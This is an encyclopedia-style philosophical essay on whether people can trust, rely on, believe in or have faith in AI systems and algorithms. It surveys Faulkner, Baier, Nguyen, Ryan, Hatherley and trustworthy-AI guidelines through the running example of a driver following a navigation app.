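# Trust in AI and Faith in Algorithms: Whether the Difference Matters

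## What trust, faith, belief and reliance mean

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is, roughly, the attitude of people who willingly act on an AI system's output. Researchers have written about trust in machines since at least the 1970s, in settings such as aircraft, ships and factories. People also say that they believe an algorithm, rely on it or have faith in it. Philosophers mostly treat these as different attitudes, but they disagree about how to distinguish them and whether people can hold all of them toward a machine. Some hold that people can only rely on machines, and that talk of trusting them is a figure of speech. Others argue that people can genuinely trust a machine, or that what they have in algorithms is closer to faith. Still others think the label matters little as long as people follow a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

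The vocabulary comes from writing about people and God, and it needs some adapting before it applies to software. Suppose a driver has forty minutes to reach an airport. Her navigation app recommends a back road through the hills over the motorway, and she takes it. Depending on what else is true of her, she may be relying on the app, trusting it, believing it, showing faith in it, or doing several of these at once.

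### Reliance

Reliance is the least demanding of the four notions, and it is something a person does rather than feels. *On the Nature of Faith and its Relation to Trust and Belief* (Faulkner, 2023) gives three conditions for it. A person relies on something being so if she acts on the assumption that it is so, her action can succeed only if it is so, and she does not try to make it so herself. A driver meets all three if she turns off the motorway on the assumption that a back road will get her to the airport in time, will miss her flight if it does not, and does nothing to clear the road.

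The philosopher Katherine Hawley thought that acting on the assumption was enough for reliance. She imagined someone who brings ample food for two to a picnic, assuming that a friend will do the same and not wanting to seem ungenerous. Faulkner answers that this person isn't relying on the friend, because there will be plenty to eat whatever the friend does. Likewise, a driver who doesn't mind when they arrive can follow the app without relying on its route being quick. The requirement not to bring the thing about oneself excludes a father who assumes his daughter will do her homework but has left her little choice. This requirement rarely makes a difference with a navigation app, because drivers can do almost nothing about traffic.

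Faulkner also distinguishes relying on a thing from merely depending on it. An air passenger's plans depend on a valve plate in the plane's hydraulic system, but a passenger who has never heard of valve plates does not rely on one. Similarly, the driver depends on satellite clocks and on whoever last corrected the map, but she relies on the route. Relying on something also doesn't require a good opinion of it. Someone running from enemies may step onto a branch over a chasm while thinking that it may well break, and a driver lost at night may follow an app she thinks is wrong because she has nothing else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, many philosophers follow Richard Holton in holding that relying on an event means planning around the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do while doubting that it will.

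### Trusting that and trusting to

On Faulkner's account, reliance becomes trust when it is willing, and a belief can supply that willingness. To believe something is to take it to be true. In *Propositional Faith*, Howard-Snyder (2013) borrows the philosopher William Alston's fuller description, which lists the tendencies that come with a belief: to say yes when someone asks whether the thing is so, to feel that it is so, to draw conclusions from it, to reason and act on it, and to be surprised on learning that it is false. Nobody can start or stop believing something just by deciding to, and a belief ought to change with the evidence. If the driver believes that the back road is quicker, she will tell her passenger so, plan on ten spare minutes at the airport, and be surprised to meet a queue of lorries.

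If she is willing to rely on the route only because she believes it will work, she trusts *that* it will work. Philosophers call this predictive trust, and it has nothing to do with what anyone owes her. A person crossing a chasm can trust a branch in this way. Theories that treat trust as nothing more than this are called risk-assessment views, because on these views trusting means judging that the risk of relying is low.

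Trusting someone *to* do something means expecting something of them as well as relying on them. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the starting point for most later philosophy of trust, distinguishes the two by how they can fail. Someone who merely relies on another person can be disappointed, whereas someone who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

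Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates Baier's contrast with a pair of cases. A teacher notices that someone walks past the door every day at five minutes before noon, and starts to use this as the signal to leave for class. If the walker fails to appear one day, the teacher may be late and disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the walker had promised to knock and then did not, the teacher would reasonably feel betrayed. The teacher depends on the walker in both cases, but only in the second has the walker made a commitment to the teacher.

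Philosophers disagree about what the truster expects. Baier says it is good will. We can rely on a person's habits, fear or greed, but to trust them is to rely on their wishing us well. Most later writers gave this up, partly because a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting good will. Hawley, and more recently Faulkner, say the truster expects people to keep their commitments. Karen Jones says trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. On any of these accounts, the truster expects something they are owed, which is why failure can call for resentment. This attitude may be called person-directed trust.

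Such trust also leaves the other person some discretion. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, describes a man who has given his bank a standing order to send a woman the same flowers on her birthday every year. She can count on the flowers, but could say only with irony, or sourly, that she trusts him to remember. Baier thinks that to trust people is to let them decide how best to look after one's interests in some matter, and to wait a while before asking them to explain what they have done.

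Suppose the driver had phoned a cousin who lives in the hills, and the cousin had agreed to look at the back road and ring if it was blocked. She would trust the cousin to ring, and if the cousin forgot, she could fairly resent it. She can have predictive trust in the app, but philosophers of machine trust dispute whether her attitude to it can be anything like her attitude to the cousin. Hawley would use the word "trust" only for the cousin. Faulkner also applies it to the route, because her belief that the route will work makes her reliance willing, just as her trust in the cousin does. Nguyen defends a further kind of trust, an unquestioning attitude that people can take toward ropes and phones.

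### Faith

Faulkner defines faith by three conditions as well. A person has faith that something is true if she accepts it, she ordinarily keeps accepting it when she meets evidence against it, and her acceptance expresses a desire that it be true. Acceptance here means taking a positive attitude to a claim. Unlike belief, it can be voluntary, so people can praise or blame one another for it, but nobody can accept what they already believe to be false.

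Faith that something is true involves wanting it to be true, which ordinary belief does not require. Faulkner takes an example from Thomas Aquinas, in which devils may believe that God exists and is all-powerful but have no faith because they do not want this to be true. Similarly, a driver who is proud of knowing the hills and hates to see a phone do better may believe that the app's route is quicker without having faith that it is.

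Faulkner's model of resistance to evidence is the biblical Abraham, who accepted at the age of a hundred that he and his ninety-year-old wife would have a son, despite having about as good evidence against this as anyone can have against an ordinary factual claim. The driver meets weaker evidence when she passes a faded sign announcing a closure, and then two cars coming back the other way. She ought to think again if she merely believes that the road is open, but if she has faith that it is, this evidence does not ordinarily move her, partly because she wants the app to be right.

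Faith does not require reliance, so it is not just a stronger form of trust. A Christian may have faith that God is good, but Faulkner can find no particular act whose success depends on God being good. Someone who no longer drives can similarly have faith, without relying on anything, that navigation software will one day end traffic jams.

Faulkner mainly compares faith in a person with person-directed trust, and he distinguishes them by how evidence bears on each. He imagines a mother whose son, a drug addict, steals from her purse. After the first theft she can reasonably trust him with the purse again, thinking that he would not do it twice. After enough thefts she ought to believe that he will steal, and so ought to stop trusting him, whether or not she can. Her faith that he will not steal has no such limit. It may become bad for her if the relationship turns abusive, but Faulkner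 denies that this makes it defective as faith. The only limit he recognises is psychological, since nobody can keep faith in something they flatly disbelieve. This is easier to accept about a mother and her son than about a driver heading for a flooded road, although even there one could say that the fault lies in the driving rather than in the faith.

People feel resentment when someone they trusted fails to keep a commitment, because that person has failed them, but they feel disappointment when someone they had faith in falls short. A father who has faith in his daughter's new study habits will be disappointed if she drops them, but his faith put her under no obligation to him. Faulkner compares faith to love in this respect, and adds that faith, like love, can survive without any acknowledgement from its object, whereas trust tends to disappear when the other person does not recognise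 it.

Disappointment is a poor test for faith, however, because it can also follow from mere reliance, as Baier said of Kant's neighbours. A driver who arrives late but doesn't feel let down by anyone may have had faith in the route, predictive trust in it, or just no better option. Resentment is more informative, since person-directed trust is the only one of these attitudes that makes it fitting.

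Faulkner accepts that trust in persons does not follow the evidence closely. Like faith, it is partly a matter of choice, involves thinking well of the other person, and discounts some contrary evidence. A parent may lend the car to a son with a history of drink driving and manage to put that history aside. If the parent then lies awake worrying, the son still has the car but the parent no longer trusts him. The sociologist Georg Simmel had gone further and held that trust itself contains an element of faith. On Faulkner's view, the difference between trust and faith appears only once a lot of contrary evidence has built up, when trust ought to stop but faith may continue. Before then, a person who gives someone the benefit of the doubt could be showing either.

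Predictive trust doesn't allow the same latitude, because it is only a belief. If the driver has predictive trust in the app, she should take the closure sign into account at once. If she trusted the app the way she trusts her cousin, she could reasonably give it the benefit of the doubt for a while, and if she had faith in it, she could do so indefinitely without any fault in the faith. Calling her attitude predictive trust, trust or faith therefore implies a view about how much contrary evidence she may ignore.

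Some accounts do not separate faith from trust as Faulkner does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* defines faith as a trusting commitment to someone or something, so trust is part of faith. Fischer (2025), in *Faith and Trust*, argues that Christian faith is a kind of trust that involves reliance and loyalty and does not require belief, but grants that much depends on how one defines trust. These accounts model faith on religious commitment, or on commitment in general. Faulkner's is more useful for asking whether a driver trusts an app or has faith in it, because it allows her to have either attitude without the other.

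### Believing that, believing in, and faith without belief

Believing that a claim is true, as in "I believe that the back road is quicker", differs from believing in a thing, as in "I believe in this app", which in English means nearly the same as "I have faith in this app". The overlap between belief and faith is old. Faulkner points out that *credo in*, the opening words of the Nicene Creed, can be translated either way, and that Thomas Hobbes thought having faith in a man, trusting to him and believing him all mean the same.

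Howard-Snyder uses "faith in" in a modest sense. One can have faith in something for some purposes and not others. He has faith in his hiking sticks as stabilisers, for example, but not for keeping off bears. Unlike "faith that", "faith in" also involves entrusting one's welfare to the thing in some way. In this sense, the driver can naturally be said to have faith in the app on city streets but not on mountain tracks. For Faulkner, the object of "faith in" is a person, and such faith expresses something like love. On his view, saying that one believes in an app would be an exaggeration, or shorthand for having faith that it will work.

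A sharper dispute is whether faith that something is so includes believing it. Howard-Snyder thinks it does not. In his example, a man talking about the bad economy and his retirement plans says he is in doubt about whether he will recover his losses but still has faith that he will. For Howard-Snyder, being in doubt means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim, because the grounds on each side look about equal. A person can have doubts about a claim, meaning he sees some reasons against it, and still believe it. The man's remark does not sound odd, and if he can mean it, he has faith without belief.

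Something must take the place of the belief, and Howard-Snyder suggests that a working assumption is enough. He describes a fellow hiker who was bitten by a rattlesnake a long day's walk from the nearest highway in either direction. The hiker's map gave no reason to prefer either way, but he judged going on slightly better than going back and stumbled forward on the assumption that help lay ahead. He would not have asserted that it did, and would not have been surprised to be wrong. A driver whose phone loses its signal at a fork, with only an old guess left on the screen, can be in much the same state.

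Malcolm and Scott (2017), in *Faith, Belief and Fictionalism*, defend the older view that faith requires belief. On that view, the man with the retirement savings has lost his faith for as long as he is in doubt, so describing him as having faith assumes what Howard-Snyder set out to prove. Loose talk may explain how the remark sounds. People call a fridge empty when there is food in it, and a man who professes faith in a recovery may only mean that he is in favour of one. Steadfastness doesn't require giving up belief either. Malcolm and Scott describe a devoted father who hears bad reports of his daughter from reputable sources, worries and questions himself, and still believes that she is a good person.

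Malcolm and Scott's most serious objection is that if assumptions can stand in for belief, nothing separates the faithful from people who are pretending. A citizen of North Korea who does not believe the propaganda may still, for her own safety, talk and plan on the assumption that the leader is great and noble. She has no faith in him, and Malcolm and Scott say this is because she lacks belief.

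Howard-Snyder (2018) replies in *Three Arguments to Think that Faith Does Not Entail Belief* that people who say they have faith while in doubt may sometimes be speaking loosely, but this does not show that they always are, and many would insist, if asked, that they meant it strictly. This seems right, since an appeal to loose talk could explain away almost any usage. The pretence objection is harder to answer. Howard-Snyder's account also requires a person to care about the claim and think it would be good if it were true, which probably excludes the frightened citizen but less clearly excludes a pretender who would love the story to be true.

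Faulkner agrees with Howard-Snyder that faith does not require belief, but for a different reason. If faith included belief, he argues, that belief would be irrational, because people would keep it against undefeated evidence. He prefers to say that faith requires only the absence of disbelief. Both think faith must be resilient, but Howard-Snyder, unlike Faulkner, thinks the resilience can lie in conduct. A supporter of Barack Obama who lowers his estimate of victory after bad news, but keeps giving his evenings and money to the campaign, still has faith that Obama will win. By that standard, the driver could admit that her chances on the back road are now no better than even, press on with the same resolve, and have a faith that fits her evidence. Faith in an algorithm therefore ordinarily involves ignoring evidence on Faulkner's stricter definition, but need not on Howard-Snyder's.

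### Definitions from research on organisations and automation

Psychologists and engineers who study how people work with machines needed a notion of trust that they could measure. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of that research, Lee and See quote many definitions and identify the most widely used as one that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman gave in 1995, when writing about trust between people in organisations. They defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other.

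Lee and See themselves define trust more simply, as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They specify that an agent can be another person or a piece of automation. The driver's situation fits this definition because she has a goal, does not know what lies ahead on the back road, and could miss her flight.

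They call trust an attitude, rather than a willingness as Mayer and colleagues did, to distinguish it from what people go on to do. They use a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and other factors affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. The driver may trust the app but take the motorway anyway, because setting up the phone is too much trouble for the minutes it would save.

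Lee and See's definition, like the philosophers' accounts, involves vulnerability. Baier first defined trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will, so her truster risks being wronged. Under Lee and See's definition, the risk can be any failure to help, even if nobody promised anything and nobody is betrayed. One of the older definitions they quote, from the sociologist Bernard Barber, includes moral obligations and a special concern for others' interests, which is close to person-directed trust. Their own definition leaves that element out.

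What remains is close to predictive trust but differs in two ways. Predictive trust is a belief, whereas Lee and See treat beliefs as the information on which trust is based. A person can also have predictive trust about something she regards as certain, but Lee and See make uncertainty part of the situation, so there is no trust to measure when nothing is in question and nothing is at risk. They also don't mention the marks of faith, which are wanting the machine to succeed for its own sake and holding on against the evidence.

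One of Lee and See's examples of people trusting automation when they should not shows how much this vocabulary leaves open. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. A philosopher would also want to know whether the crew simply held a false belief about their position or dismissed signs that something was wrong, and whether they could afterwards have accused anyone of letting them down.

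## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* could have blamed the people who built or maintained the ship's navigation system, but it would have been odd to blame the system itself. Many philosophers conclude from cases like this that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Nickel (2011) notes in *Trust in Technological Systems* that philosophers of trust have long used machines as the standard example of something we rely on without trusting. Holton wrote in 1994 that when our trust is broken we feel betrayed, not just disappointed as we would be "if a machine let us down". Jones wrote in 1996 that "one can only trust things that have wills".

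Several writers have since applied the thought to AI. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), who reject its conclusion in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out their argument in three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will toward the person trusting it, or keeps to moral obligations toward that person.
2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
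3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, people who say they trust an AI system either mean that they rely on it or are mistaken about what sort of thing it is. Calling a machine trustworthy or untrustworthy would be a category mistake, like calling a number blue. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the expert group behind the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense" for this reason. In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) traces such objections to a premise in the older literature on trust, that trust involves a human.

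### Ryan's three accounts of trust

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, defends the argument by going through the main theories of trust and asking whether AI could satisfy each. On what he calls the rational account, to trust is to weigh the pros and cons and predict that someone will perform, whatever their motive. This is close to predictive trust. On the affective account, which he takes from Baier and Jones, the person trusted must act out of good will and be moved by the thought that the truster is counting on them. On the normative account, they must have a commitment to the truster, who expects them to perform because they ought to. The affective and normative accounts both describe person-directed trust. Ryan compares the three by their components:

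| Component | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can AI satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truster is confident that the other will perform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The truster believes that the other is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The truster is vulnerable to what the other does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The other could betray the truster | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motive required of the other | None | Good will | Commitment | No |

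A passenger in a self-driving car can meet the first three conditions, since she may be confident that it will get her home, think it competent, and be hurt if it fails. Ryan doesn't think public nervousness about AI matters, because people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. He treats competence as an engineering problem, one that chess programs, for example, have overcome since the early 1990s.

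People can be disappointed when a computer will not start, a lift is out of order or a dog tears up the sofa, but they have not been betrayed. Ryan discusses a harder case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning an autonomous car with a robot chauffeur. His wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot will not drive through a red light because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani says he would feel let down, but admits it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, since its programming left it no freedom to do anything else.

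AI also lacks the motives that the affective and normative accounts require. Engineers can program a system to imitate an emotional reaction, but Ryan argues that nothing matters to a system that feels nothing, so it cannot be moved by someone's counting on it. The normative account requires the trusted party to be able to judge whether there is good reason to break a trust. For example, if a man's friend asks him to keep a secret, and the secret is that the friend has a politician tied up in his basement, the man should go to the police. The normative account also requires the trusted party to be able to take the blame for failing, and Ryan thinks AI cannot do this.

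That leaves the rational account, which Ryan says describes reliance rather than trust. In an example he borrows from Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, so the rational account implies that they trust him, which seems wrong. Ryan also draws on Onora O'Neill, who observes that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust them. Former enemies who sign a peace treaty, for example, may trust each other despite their history.

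These examples show that predicting what people will do differs from trusting them in Baier's sense, but not that only the second is trust. *Pluralism about trust* (2026) considers the possibility that trust comes in several forms. If it does, a machine that cannot be trusted in one way may still be trusted in another. Ryan's alternative label, "reliance", is also too coarse. Reliance is a way of acting, so Nickel instead contrasts trust with the judgement that something is reliable. A driver who follows her app with complete confidence is relying on it, and so is one who follows it only because she is lost and has nothing else. Any account of people's attitudes to machines needs to distinguish these two drivers, whether or not the first one's confidence counts as trust.

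People also seem to trust some things that are not human. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al mentions animals and institutions as counterexamples to the claim that AI lacks the features needed for trust. Ryan can accept institutions, since companies and hospitals make commitments or consist of people who do. Animals are harder for him, because a blind person may well say she trusts her guide dog, though nobody holds a dog morally responsible. An affective account could allow this trust if the dog's attachment to her counts as good will, and would still exclude a machine that feels nothing. Al does not think people should extend trust to AI, however. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, he argues that trust has a specific function that is absent from people's dealings with AI systems such as Google Maps.

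### Doctors and diagnostic systems

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, applies the argument to medicine. He compares a thief with a patient. The thief has noticed that a homeowner is out from nine to seven every Monday, and relies on her keeping to this when he plans a burglary. The patient, who has chronic pain, goes to the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years. Both rely on another person, but only the patient trusts that person. Hatherley considers two explanations of the difference and argues that AI does not qualify for trust under either.

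One explanation of how trusting a doctor differs from relying on her is that the patient believes she has the right motives. Russell Hardin held that to trust someone is to believe that they take your interests into account because they are yours. He added that he would not, in the usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton, even if it were programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them. The other explanation is that trust puts the doctor under an obligation, so the patient can blame her if she fails to meet it. If a diagnostic system misses a disease and the patient dies, people will look for someone to blame among the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital. Hatherley concludes that trusting an AI is like trusting the sun to rise in the east. He is supremely confident that the sun will do so, but he cannot trust it to in any familiar sense.

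Whether this matters to patients depends on what the system is for. If doctors use AI as they use a stethoscope, patients will rely on its accuracy and still trust the doctor who interprets the results. But if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, Hatherley thinks doctors will be obliged to defer to it. For the most important decisions, patients would then depend on something they cannot trust, and he fears their relationships with doctors would become shallower.

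This seems partly right. A doctor who defers to a system can still choose it carefully, notice unusual cases, explain the result and answer for what happens, and a patient can trust her to do all this. But Baier understood trusting people as involving leaving them some discretion, and a doctor who should always follow the system's diagnosis has less of it to use on the patient's behalf.

### Whether the word shifts responsibility

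Ryan also has a practical reason for dropping the word "trustworthy". The Commission's expert group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself, as well as its designers and the organisations that use it. Ryan fears that calling the technology trustworthy helps those designers and organisations avoid responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash caused by a fault in its car's decision-making, and suspects that carmakers would do so if they could. He proposes the term "reliable AI" instead, which leaves responsibility with the people who develop, sell and use the systems.

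Others share the worry. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt, who write about technology and society, complain that the marketing that presents AI as trustworthy also presents it as beyond its creators' control once it has been released. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy thinks talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to treat it as more than a tool. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) similarly says that the phrase "trustworthy AI" adds to a general tendency to describe AI as if it were human, whereas talk of reliance does not.

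These claims are about the effects of a word, but their defenders argue for them without measuring those effects. The guidelines themselves list accountability among the requirements for trustworthy AI, and Ryan quotes with approval their demand for mechanisms to ensure responsibility. A carmaker could also use the word "reliable" to avoid blame, by saying that its car had an excellent record and that nobody could have foreseen the crash. Victims get their protection from a rule about who must pay, which can apply whether the manufacturer calls its car "trustworthy" or "reliable".

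Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, objects that reserving the concept of trust for agents also limits people's ability to distrust anything else. Suppose someone suspects an AI shopping assistant of steering her toward whatever earns its owner the most. She can hardly complain that it is unreliable, because it may be doing this very reliably. Ryan would presumably tell her to distrust the company that owns it.

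### Trust in the makers

Ryan thinks users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms to show them related products, and trust the company to protect them from fraud. Jeff Buechner and Tavani had argued that people can trust a whole network of humans, organisations and artificial agents, just as they can resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular member of staff. Ryan thinks this comparison works against them, because resentment of the airline as a whole gives no reason to single out one part, human or artificial, as something the passenger trusts.

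Gloria Origgi has suggested that trust in an artefact is simply trust in the people behind it. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge not to crumble trusts the people who built it and those in charge of maintaining it. "I trust this app" could then be literally true, although the real object of the trust would be the people behind the app.

Nickel objects that this misidentifies what we rely on. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition firing, which is something the car does, not Honda's employees. He proposes that we can trust something to perform in a certain way only if we, or someone we care about, could rely on it to perform that way. He doesn't rely on Honda's employees to fire the ignition, so he doesn't trust them to fire it. If he trusts anything to do so, it must be the car.

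Nickel also argues from the anger people feel when machines fail them, for example when their car doesn't start or their computer fails to print a dissertation's final chapter. This anger is different from anger at the manufacturer or oneself, and from regret about the outcome. A failed prediction alone ought to leave people puzzled, not angry. People get annoyed with a vending machine that takes their money and gives nothing back, though they have no reason to be angry with a coin for landing tails. Nickel infers that people feel entitled to an artefact's performance, and he bases an account of trust in machines on this attitude.

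The ignition example is a good objection to Origgi but not to Ryan. Ryan would agree that nobody trusts Honda's staff to fire the ignition, and would add that people only rely on the car to do it, rather than trust it. Origgi could reply that the driver trusts Honda to have built a car that starts. The argument from anger is harder to answer this way, but it shows at most that people have such an attitude toward machines. Nickel says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that the attitude is legitimate in the deepest sense.

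A simpler reason to keep trust in the makers separate from attitudes to the machine is that either can exist without the other. A driver may suspect that the company behind her navigation app sells her location data and still be confident that the app's routes are quick. Another driver may have no idea who made the app. By Faulkner's test, she doesn't rely on the makers, just as a passenger who has never heard of valve plates doesn't rely on one, so she can hardly be trusting them. Machine learning separates the two attitudes further, because a system's decisions often surprise the people who created it. A user can trust them to have tested the system properly and to fix it when it fails, but not to have foreseen the particular answer it gives her.

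### A separate notion of trustworthiness for AI

Zanotti and colleagues agree that present AI systems have no motives, good will or obligations, but still want to call some of them trustworthy. They think philosophers who start from rival definitions of trust will only exchange intuitions, because they disagree about which relationships count as trust. They ask instead what the notion of trustworthy AI is for, and take their answer from the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines set out four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven practical requirements based on them. Accuracy comes under only one requirement, technical robustness and safety.

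"Reliable" seems too narrow a standard for some AI systems. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of systems that detect skin cancer from images. In tests these have matched and often beaten doctors, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin. They are also opaque, so when a diagnosis is wrong, it may be impossible to reconstruct how the system reached it and unclear who should answer for it. People want such systems to be accurate, fair, reasonably transparent and subject to human oversight. Zanotti and colleagues call systems that meet all these demands "trustworthy".

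They treat this as a different notion from trustworthiness in people, though both require reliability and something more that gives the truster a kind of guarantee in a risky situation. Someone climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it has the guarantee that the colleague is morally obliged not to let go on purpose. A defendant whose sentence may depend on COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, has to look for that guarantee in the program's fairness and the oversight of its use.

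The skin cancer example supports Zanotti and colleagues less than it seems to, because a system that often misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin. Asking "reliable for whom?" is enough to catch this problem. Autonomy, transparency and oversight are better examples, since a system could be accurate for everyone and still lack all three. But they show only that AI needs a standard beyond reliability, which could be called "responsible" or "acceptable" AI. Zanotti and colleagues admit that a different word could be used, and that talk of trustworthy AI could be treated as a metaphor. They have given regulators a usable meaning for "trustworthy AI". But a machine that is trustworthy in their sense still owes nobody anything, so Ryan could accept everything they say about what AI should be like and object only to the name.

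### What ordinary usage shows

In *Trust in AI Is Not a Conceptual Confusion*, Landes, Claessens and Everett (2026) dispute the widespread view among philosophers that research on trust in AI rests on a confusion. If "I trust the AI" were nonsense, ordinary speakers ought to notice. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), reports that participants accepted the sentence as natural and meaningful, but did not accept the same sentence about the moon or the number five.

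This is evidence against the strict version of the category-mistake argument. If trusting an AI were like saying that a number has a colour, people should find it about as strange as trusting the number five. The result also weakens Hatherley's comparison with the sun, since participants judged an AI differently from the moon.

It is less clear what participants meant by "trust". Zanotti and colleagues observe that people use "trust" and "rely on" more or less interchangeably in everyday speech, and that "I trust my scale" makes sense. People use scales and AI systems to get things done, but they do not use the moon that way. If "I trust my calculator" sounds as natural as "I trust the AI", then how natural the second sentence sounds is evidence only of predictive trust. Everett and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that people think AI can have good intentions and that they can trust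 it as they trust other social agents. This would fit older findings that people apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them.

Even if they are right, a sentence can make sense and still be false. As Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) note in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, many users believe that chatbots have mental states, including emotions and consciousness, though experts often disagree. Someone who trusts a chatbot because she thinks it wishes her well understands the word "trust" but may be wrong about the chatbot. Everett and colleagues accept that how people treat AI is a separate question from whether it could really take part in a relationship of trust.

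Ryan has an answer to evidence of this sort, but it implies that people can trust machines, in the sense of having the attitude. Mark Coeckelbergh had argued that people can have a kind of "quasi trust" in robots that appear to them as social beings. Ryan replies that this is misplaced trust, but misplaced trust is still trust. Ryan can still maintain that no present machine deserves person-directed trust, and no survey of usage could refute that, because it depends on what machines are like. Defining trust more loosely would not help either. The philosopher Alberto Giubilini objects that a definition cut off from how people apply the word to one another would only change its meaning.

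### Whether a published statement of values is a commitment

The second step of the argument, that AI systems have no motives or obligations, is a claim about particular machines. Ryan wrote in 2020 about "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and set more general systems aside as speculative. Assistants that converse, plan and carry out long tasks are not narrow in that sense, and some companies now publish the values their assistants are supposed to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave.

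On the affective account, such a document gives no reason to trust a model, because it concerns what the model does and not whether it cares. Hardin would not have trusted his automaton even though it was programmed to serve his interests. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) make justified trust depend on an assistant's competence and its alignment, which roughly means having the right aims. A model that follows its published values could meet that standard but not Ryan's.

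The normative account leaves more room for trust in machines, because a published standard lets users say what a model was supposed to do, not only what it usually does. A model that could weigh the reasons behind the standard, and not just apply its rules, would have something like the ability that Ryan requires in his example of the kidnapped politician. It would still not meet his other requirement, because it could not take the blame. The commitment in the Model Spec is OpenAI's, so if a model departs from it, users can hold only the company to account.

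## The view that people can really trust a machine

Ryan and Hatherley think nobody can trust a machine, because machines have no good will and make no commitments. Nguyen defends a kind of trust that requires neither. Trusting something in his sense means relying on it without stopping to ask whether it will work. People can trust a climbing rope, the ground, their own memory or Google Search this way, as well as a friend.

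### Not asking whether it will work

People walking on a pavement usually think about other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they look before each step and keep testing the ground as they put their weight on it. They rely on the ground in both places, but Nguyen thinks they trust it only on the pavement. He quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust stiles, bridges or the churned-up earth on either side of them. Since a runner often has nowhere else to step, the warning must mean that she should slow down and pay attention while she relies on these things, not that she should avoid relying on them.

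Nguyen noticed the same difference in his attitude to people after another driver swerved across a country highway and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before, and he would have judged their good will to be the same, but he could no longer drive without worrying about them. If this was a loss of trust, then some of what people call trust in one another also consists of not questioning each other.

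The attitude has two parts, which Nguyen models on Holton's account of resolutions. Someone who makes a resolution intends to do something and also intends to resist whatever might deflect her. Someone who trusts a rope is disposed to accept at once that it will hold and to turn away questions about whether it will. If the driver in the hills trusts her app in this way, she follows its directions and doesn't take up her passenger's remark that the motorway might have been quicker. She would think again at a police roadblock, because this trust gives way to strong reasons, but it holds against weaker ones that would ordinarily count against believing that the route is quick. Nguyen distinguishes this trust, in which people don't consider the question at all, from faith as Lara Buchak describes it, in which they consider the question but ignore contrary evidence.

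People can develop an unquestioning attitude toward something they once doubted. Novice climbers may have read that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still worry about the rope halfway up a wall. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off, repeatedly, until falling bores them. They had good evidence from the start, and may already have had predictive trust in the rope, but on Nguyen's account they trust it only once they have stopped thinking about it.

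A person can also have this attitude and still have general doubts. A researcher who studies how unreliable memory is can trust her own memory as long as she doesn't question what she remembers about breakfast or the time of a doctor's appointment. An engineer who knows a language model's error rate could trust the model in the same way each time she uses it.

### Betrayal by one's own memory

Nguyen accepts Baier's test for trust, the possibility of betrayal, and argues that trust in objects can pass it. Earthquake survivors have written of being betrayed by the ground. People also feel betrayed by a failing memory or trembling hands, although a memory has no good will and has promised nothing. Nguyen argues that this is because people act on what they remember without checking it first, so when memory fails, they find that a part of themselves no longer works with the rest.

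Things outside the body can come to play a similar role. Nguyen and his spouse keep a shared shopping list in an online document, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it. He doesn't ask who added an item or whether it was a mistake, so he acts on the list much as he would on his memory of his own decisions. This may explain why he is only annoyed when a bookshelf collapses but reacts more sharply when his car's steering fails or his computer mouse starts to move erratically. Farmers rely on the weather, but they don't make it part of how they act, and Nguyen has rarely seen anyone describe the weather as betraying them.

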